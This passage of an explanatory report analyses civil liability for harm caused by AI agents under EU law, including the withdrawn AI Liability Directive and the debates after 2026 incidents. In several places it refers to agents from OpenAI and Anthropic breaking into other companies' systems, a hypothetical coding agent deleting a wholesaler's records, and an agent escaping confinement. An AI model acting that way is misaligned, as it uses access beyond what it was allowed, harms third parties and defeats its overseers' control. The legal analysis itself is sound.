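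Channelling liability to the provider would make more sense for hosted models. There are few leading providers, they are rich, and they can stop an agent anywhere in the world. A statute could let them recover from careless deployers, although nuclear law does not let operators recover from careless suppliers. The statute would probably need an exception to the 2024 directive, which makes other manufacturers liable too. The EU has already made such an exception for nuclear accidents, which the directive leaves to the conventions.

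American nuclear law also requires the operators of all other plants to contribute after a serious accident at any one plant, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. A similar pool of AI developers could pay for accidents that would bankrupt any one of them. Each member would also have a financial interest in how carefully its competitors train their models.

### Evidence on safety

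The model predicts that liability makes people more careful. The evidence is mixed, and none of it comes from AI agents.

In a 2004 article, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared traffic deaths in all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when some states introduced compulsory car insurance and others adopted "no-fault" laws. Under no-fault laws, injured people claim from their own insurer and have only a limited right to sue the other driver. This reduction in liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Wider insurance cover also led to more deaths, as one would expect if insurers cannot watch how their customers drive.

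A driver risks injury as well as a lawsuit. The managers of a software firm are in no physical danger from their coding agent, so liability might matter more to them than it does to drivers.

Bertolini doubts that product liability leads manufacturers to make safer products. He notes that claimants in 25 EU states brought only 798 product liability cases between 2000 and 2016, whereas Americans bring tens of thousands a year under similar rules. Since European products are not clearly safer or more dangerous than American ones, he infers that litigation has little to do with safety. But manufacturers sell many of the same products on both continents. If fear of American juries makes a car safer, European buyers benefit too, so comparing safety on the two continents would not reveal the effect of litigation.

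Bertolini also relies on a study of small aircraft. In 1994, the United States exempted their manufacturers from product liability once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once the exemption applied. Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) puts the reduction at about 13.6%. Bertolini instead cites the study for the claim that the number of accidents did not change.

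This result mainly concerns owners and pilots, who apparently took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. It is little evidence about manufacturers, who had built the aircraft decades earlier and no longer controlled them. The passer-by in the robot case would not behave like these pilots, since she does not control the robot, but a deployer might. If the provider paid for every accident, the deployer would have less reason to restrict its agent, which is an argument for keeping careless deployers liable.

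Bertolini claims that reputation and safety rules have the effects that lawyers attribute to liability. He cites Boeing, whose share price fell immediately after two crashes of its 737 MAX, long before any court could decide a claim. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo provide further evidence. Using patents and product approvals, they showed that manufacturers responded with new technology to reduce radiation doses after American newspapers reported in 2009 that scanners had given patients excessive doses.

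However, reputation protects customers better than it protects strangers. Passengers can avoid an airline, and hospitals can buy another scanner. The wholesaler never chose the agent that deleted its records, and the software firm's clients may not care as long as their own data are safe. Reputation also works only if the public learns of the accident, and some of the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered in 2026 had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

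Liability can make an industry less safe if it keeps old products in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that the liability costs of American small-aircraft makers rose 775% between 1976 and 1986, which reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying old ones, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also encouraged people to buy home-built aircraft, which crash more often.

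Agents do not age the way aircraft do, because a provider can withdraw an old hosted model overnight. Home-built aircraft are the more worrying parallel, because if liability made hosted agents expensive, some users would switch to models they can download and run themselves, with weaker safeguards and no provider monitoring their use.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, found a similar effect across American states. They estimated that laws restricting liability between 1981 and 2000 prevented about 24,000 non-road accidental deaths overall, although one type of restriction increased them. They attribute this to lower liability costs, which make medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper. That explanation would apply to an AI agent that helps doctors, but hardly to one that sells kettles.

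### Evidence on innovation

Galasso and Luo also studied what happens when liability reaches a supplier deep in the production chain. In the 1980s, a small American company called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with a material made from DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont, which had earned a few cents from each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but at great expense. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling such materials to makers of permanent implants.

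Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this wave of lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. Patents for the materials themselves did not change significantly, because implants were only a tiny part of the suppliers' market. The lawsuits therefore hurt the implant makers, most of which had done nothing wrong. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers that had only delivered materials that met the agreed specification.

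Like DuPont, a model provider might refuse to supply a whole industry. It may earn only a few thousand euros a year from a maker of delivery robots, yet face unlimited liability for the injuries the robots cause. But protecting providers as Congress protected DuPont would give up much more safety, because a model determines the agent's next step and its provider can change how it does so, whereas Teflon had no influence on where it was placed in a patient's jaw. A provider worried about robots can also charge their makers more or require a geofence, and either would be better than leaving the market.

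## What the EU's liability debates show

The EU's institutions have been trying to agree on liability rules for AI since 2017. Only one of their proposals, the 2024 Product Liability Directive, has become law. Most of the others failed because member states did not want them.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. Its resolution became famous for suggesting that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" required to compensate for any damage they cause. Parliament only asked the Commission to study this idea, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

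Electronic personhood would let victims sue the agent itself when every human involved had been careful. A company can already owe damages even if nobody can tell which employee was careless. But a company usually has capital, while an agent has only what someone gives it. If the law required each agent to hold €50,000, the wholesaler, which lost €150,000, would recover a third of its loss. If the agent's liability replaced that of the firms behind it, those firms would owe nothing more, and could limit their losses by giving risky tasks to agents with the smallest permitted fund.

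A legislature that wanted insurance to cover the whole loss could require the operator to buy it, so making the AI system a legal person would add nothing. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found it unnecessary in 2019. The European Parliament dropped it in its 2020 draft, under which AI systems have no legal personality.

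### From strict liability to easier proof

The European Parliament adopted its 2020 resolution on operator liability by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, drafted it, so strict liability for AI had support beyond the left. Victims would have had 30 years to claim for an injury and 10 years for damage to property. But Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws, so it could only ask the Commission to propose one.

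The Commission responded in September 2022 with a more cautious plan. According to its *AI Liability Directive* (2022), it considered strict liability and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, but decided to start by easing the burden of proof and review later whether strict liability was necessary. Most businesses that answered the public consultation thought strict liability disproportionate, while citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported it. The Commission decided against even reversing the burden of proof because it feared this would hamper innovation and slow the adoption of AI.

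The proposal covered fault claims by any victim, including companies, for any kind of damage. It would therefore have been more useful to the wholesaler than the product liability rules, which the Commission proposed to revise at the same time.

### Disclosure and causation in the server case

The AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants to obtain evidence and to prove causation.

Courts could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If the coding agent were high-risk, the wholesaler would first ask the software firm for its logs. If the firm refused, the wholesaler could ask a court to order disclosure before suing anyone. It would need enough facts to make its claim plausible, such as server records of a login from the firm's network. The court could order the firm to preserve evidence and disclose what was necessary and proportionate,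 while protecting trade secrets. If the firm ignored such an order after the wholesaler had sued it, the court would presume the firm had breached its duty of care, unless the firm proved otherwise.

However, an agent that repairs databases is probably not high-risk, so the wholesaler could not have used this procedure. It could not have obtained the model provider's records either. In the Council of the European Union's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), which collects responses from 14 governments, France pointed out that the proposal did not cover providers of general-purpose models, even though the final AI Act gives them substantial duties.

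The rule on causation applied to all AI systems. It divided the causal chain into two links, from the firm's fault to the agent's act and from the agent's act to the damage. The court would presume only the link between the fault and the act, and only if the wholesaler established three things:

1. The software firm breached a duty of care that was directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
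2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that this breach influenced what the agent did.
3. What the agent did caused the damage.

Because the coding agent is not high-risk, the court would also have to find that proving the presumed link is excessively difficult for the wholesaler.

The wholesaler could probably show that the agent's delete command destroyed its records, and that open internet access made the break-in more likely. It would still have to prove that leaving the access open was careless, as in an ordinary fault claim. If it did, the court would presume that this carelessness led to the deletion unless the firm proved otherwise.

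The presumption could have decided the case if nobody knew whether a precaution would have worked. Suppose again that the experts think restricted access would have had a 60% chance of stopping the agent, which is probably too low to prove causation in Germany. Under the presumption, the firm would have to prove that the agent would have got in anyway, and a 40% chance wouldn't be enough. A wholesaler that owned its server could then recover its loss, less a share for its own carelessness.

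### Objections to the proposal

Mindy Duffourc, a private law scholar, argues in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* that the proposal did nothing for a victim who could not prove fault. The Commission left the definition of fault to national law, but in her view the fundamental difficulty with AI is finding a legally responsible person who was at fault. If the software firm had confined its agent properly and the agent had still escaped, the presumption would not have applied.

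Governments mostly objected to the proposal's complexity. The Netherlands thought it would leave Dutch victims worse off, because a claimant would have to meet every condition and the defendant could prolong the case by disputing each one. The Dutch government's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised it but the steering failed. The parents would have to show which had happened before they could rely on the presumption. The Dutch government wanted a simpler presumption that covered the whole causal link between the defendant's fault and the damage.

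Belgium thought the presumption would help little if the deployer's fault was poor monitoring. Monitoring normally starts after the system has produced an output, so the deployer could easily show that better monitoring would not have prevented that output. This objection is good for a program that makes a single decision, such as rejecting a loan application, but weaker for an agent that works in many steps. Someone watching the coding agent could have stopped it after it logged in to the wholesaler's server and before it deleted anything.

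The proposal also left out damage from human decisions based on an AI system's advice. Belgium repeated an objection from Hacker's *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022) that firms could avoid the rules by having staff rubber-stamp the system's output. If an employee had clicked "approve" on each deletion without reading it, the software firm could have argued that the presumption did not apply, though the wholesaler could still have sued over the employee's carelessness.

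In a later study for Parliament's research service, Hacker (2024) criticised the Commission for examining too few options and cutting short its analysis of strict liability. He wanted the directive to cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software, and discussed a mixture of fault and strict liability. Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* reports that he also recommended a regulation, which would apply in every member state without national legislation.

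Covering all software would have avoided disputes about whether a program counts as AI. But governments became less willing to support the proposal as it did more to help victims. Denmark cited the study as a reason for caution, fearing that a wider presumption would push suppliers of low-risk systems to pay for safeguards meant for high-risk ones.

Bertolini thought adopting the directive unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it. He expected judges to avoid such a complicated text and rely instead on familiar national rules, particularly strict liability. Companies would then face the same differences between countries as before, and the directive would stand in the way of a better law.

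This judgment seems too harsh on one point, because the presumption could have helped a German claimant who had proved fault but not causation. The Commission also planned to consider strict liability in a later review. But it scheduled that review for five years after national legislatures had adopted the rules, and many of the same governments would have had to approve any change. Bertolini was probably right that a weak directive would have delayed a stronger one.

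### How the proposal ended

According to the European Parliament's chronology, *AI liability directive*, work on the proposal stopped until the EU had agreed on the AI Act, then resumed in 2024. In February 2025, the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Voss was now responsible for this proposal in Parliament. According to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he hoped to combine Europe's 27 liability laws but said he would consider dropping the text if it added no value. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that after the Commission's announcement, he and Benifei, an Italian Socialist, wrote to ask the Commission to update the directive and include it in its next digital simplification package.

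In May 2025, a draft opinion from Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical scenarios instead of real data (BABL AI, *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*). The criticism was fair at the time, though the incidents of 2026 have since provided real examples.

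The Commission formally withdrew its AI liability proposal in October 2025. On 3 December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided by an overwhelming majority not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, explains that the centre-right opposed a lawsuit and that progressive members dropped the idea to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

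Duffourc mentions pressure from large technology companies after the American election of November 2024, but she thinks the directive always had weak support in Europe. The governments' comments, which the Council circulated three weeks before the election, support her view. France was already asking not to resume negotiations, and recalled that most governments had expressed serious reservations in May 2024.

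Even if the directive had not been withdrawn, it would have come too late for people harmed in 2026. Parliament did not plan to vote on it until February 2026. Negotiations with the Council would have followed, member states would then have had two years to pass national laws, and the rules would have applied only to damage after that.

### The dispute after the 2026 incidents

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reopened the question. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members of Parliament now saw gaps in the law that left individuals and European businesses without full protection when large companies' experiments caused harm. In a written question (E-10-2026-003743), some members asked the Commission to revive the directive.

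On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated global rules for AI, and liability became one of the main disputes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. She compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes in someone's house.

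Companies have no claim under the 2024 directive, so the comparison fits a person with a burnt sofa better than the companies that the agents broke into. A law on testing would have to let companies claim as victims to cover incidents like those of 2026.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. But Voss, from the same group, proposed an international inspection body for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before release, incident notification and liability requirements.

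According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the AI Liability Directive but met "big reluctance" in the Council. He also said the Commission saw no agreement between Parliament and the Council and expected none soon. The Council's reluctance is well documented, but neither institution had adopted a position when the Commission announced the directive's withdrawal, so they had never tried to reach a final agreement. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing the work.

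After OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc, citing Politico, describes it as similar to what the Socialists and Greens want. It would probably also cover the model in the server case, if that model could break into systems without help. How much the wholesaler gained would depend on whether it required proof of fault and whether it covered lost business data.

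In November, Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, held a seminar on chatbots that harm children, the subject of its *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026). Such cases may attract more public sympathy than a wholesaler's lost records, but the 2024 directive already covers medically recognised psychological damage. A reform limited to children and chatbots could therefore leave the largest gaps open.

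### Safety rules in place of liability

Bertolini describes a reversal in EU policy, in which the AI Act replaced civil liability at the centre of the EU's plans for AI. The Act sets requirements that companies must meet before anything goes wrong. Opponents of the AI Liability Directive cited this shift as an argument against it. The internal market committee wanted to see first how well the AI Act and the new product liability rules worked.

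The EU has since postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which weakens this argument because nobody can yet observe how well those duties work. The delay would also have weakened the withdrawn directive. To use the directive's presumption against the provider of a high-risk system, a claimant would have had to prove a breach of those same duties.

The duties for general-purpose models do apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It sent several developers requests for information later that month and is looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the rules' first enforcement test. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

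Testing may be a weak point in her argument. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. If an agent escaped from a closed test, its developer could argue that it was never tested in real-world conditions. This defence would not work for a model that was already on the market.

Under the Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As Benifei points out, such a fine punishes the company without compensating anyone. If the model provider in the server case paid €15 million, the wholesaler would still bear its €150,000 loss.

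A fine can still make a provider more careful, because the provider's incentive depends on how much it pays, not on who receives the money. A regulator can also act when the victims have not noticed the harm, but it has to find that the provider broke a rule. If the provider followed all the rules and its model still broke into a server, the regulator could not fine it, just as a victim would have no fault claim against a careful firm.

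European competition law combines fines with compensation. When the Commission has found that companies formed a cartel, national courts cannot contradict that finding, so a customer who paid too much only has to prove that the cartel caused a loss. A similar rule could let the wholesaler rely on a Commission decision that a provider had broken the AI Act. A German court would still have to decide whether the breached duty was meant to protect individual businesses.

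### Twenty-seven sets of rules

The Commission's main argument for the directive was that national laws would otherwise diverge. It estimated that its plan would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, mainly through greater legal certainty and less variation between countries. As evidence that national legislation was coming, it cited the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal, which mentioned plans to clarify liability.

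This prediction has held up poorly so far. In 2024, Portugal told the Council that it had no specific rules on liability for AI. Czechia saw no clear need for such rules, because it thought its existing strict liability rules should protect victims well enough and it had no experience yet with cases involving AI.

Bertolini cites Germany's act on automated driving and an Italian bill on AI as examples of fragmentation. Italy is the better example, because the German act mostly adapted motor vehicle rules that already differed between countries. The Italian bill became law in September 2025 and authorises the government to write rules that protect victims in civil claims over AI, including rules on the burden of proof. Italy may therefore adopt on its own the kind of rule that the EU failed to agree on.

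The most important differences today come from the national civil codes. If the wholesaler rents its server, it could have a good claim in France or Czechia but none in Germany. The withdrawn directive would not have changed this, because it left the definitions of fault and damage to national law. It would have harmonised some rules on evidence, which also differ widely according to the governments' answers to the Council.

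| Country | Evidence before a lawsuit | If the victim sues the wrong firm |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Generally not available | The victim can probably not recover the extra costs |
| Belgium | Not available | The victim can bring another firm into the case, but may bear some costs |
| Finland | Only if it might disappear or become hard to present | The victim pays the winner's costs |
| France | A judge can order it for a legitimate reason, even from third parties | The loser normally pays, but the judge can decide otherwise |
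| Lithuania | Only if it might be hard to present later | The court can replace the defendant and continue |
| Poland | Mainly if it might be hard to obtain later | The court can bring the right firm into the case |

A wholesaler that doesn't know whose agent entered its server would be much better off in France or Lithuania than in Finland. The directive would have reduced these differences only for high-risk systems, so it would not have reduced them in the server case.

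Several governments thought such rules should be left to national law. Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit. Lithuania thought it interfered too much with national procedure, and France did not want the EU's Court of Justice to judge whether French rights of appeal against disclosure orders were adequate. The Netherlands wanted judges to be free to decide what follows from a refusal to disclose. Italy could accept a presumption of causation if it did not become a "veiled" form of strict liability.

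Duffourc thinks harmonisation might work better from the bottom up, with national judges adapting their own rules to AI. This would allow for the differences between national civil codes, but it depends on victims bringing cases, and a company with a small loss may not want to pay for a lawsuit that would settle the law.

Yet the same governments had just accepted similar tools in the Product Liability Directive, which also contains disclosure orders and presumptions of causation. The EU first harmonised product liability law in 1985, whereas the AI Liability Directive would have affected the general law of fault in every member state. Finland suggested modelling the disclosure rules on those in the Product Liability Directive, and Belgium thought it would have been more efficient to put special rules for AI into that directive from the start.
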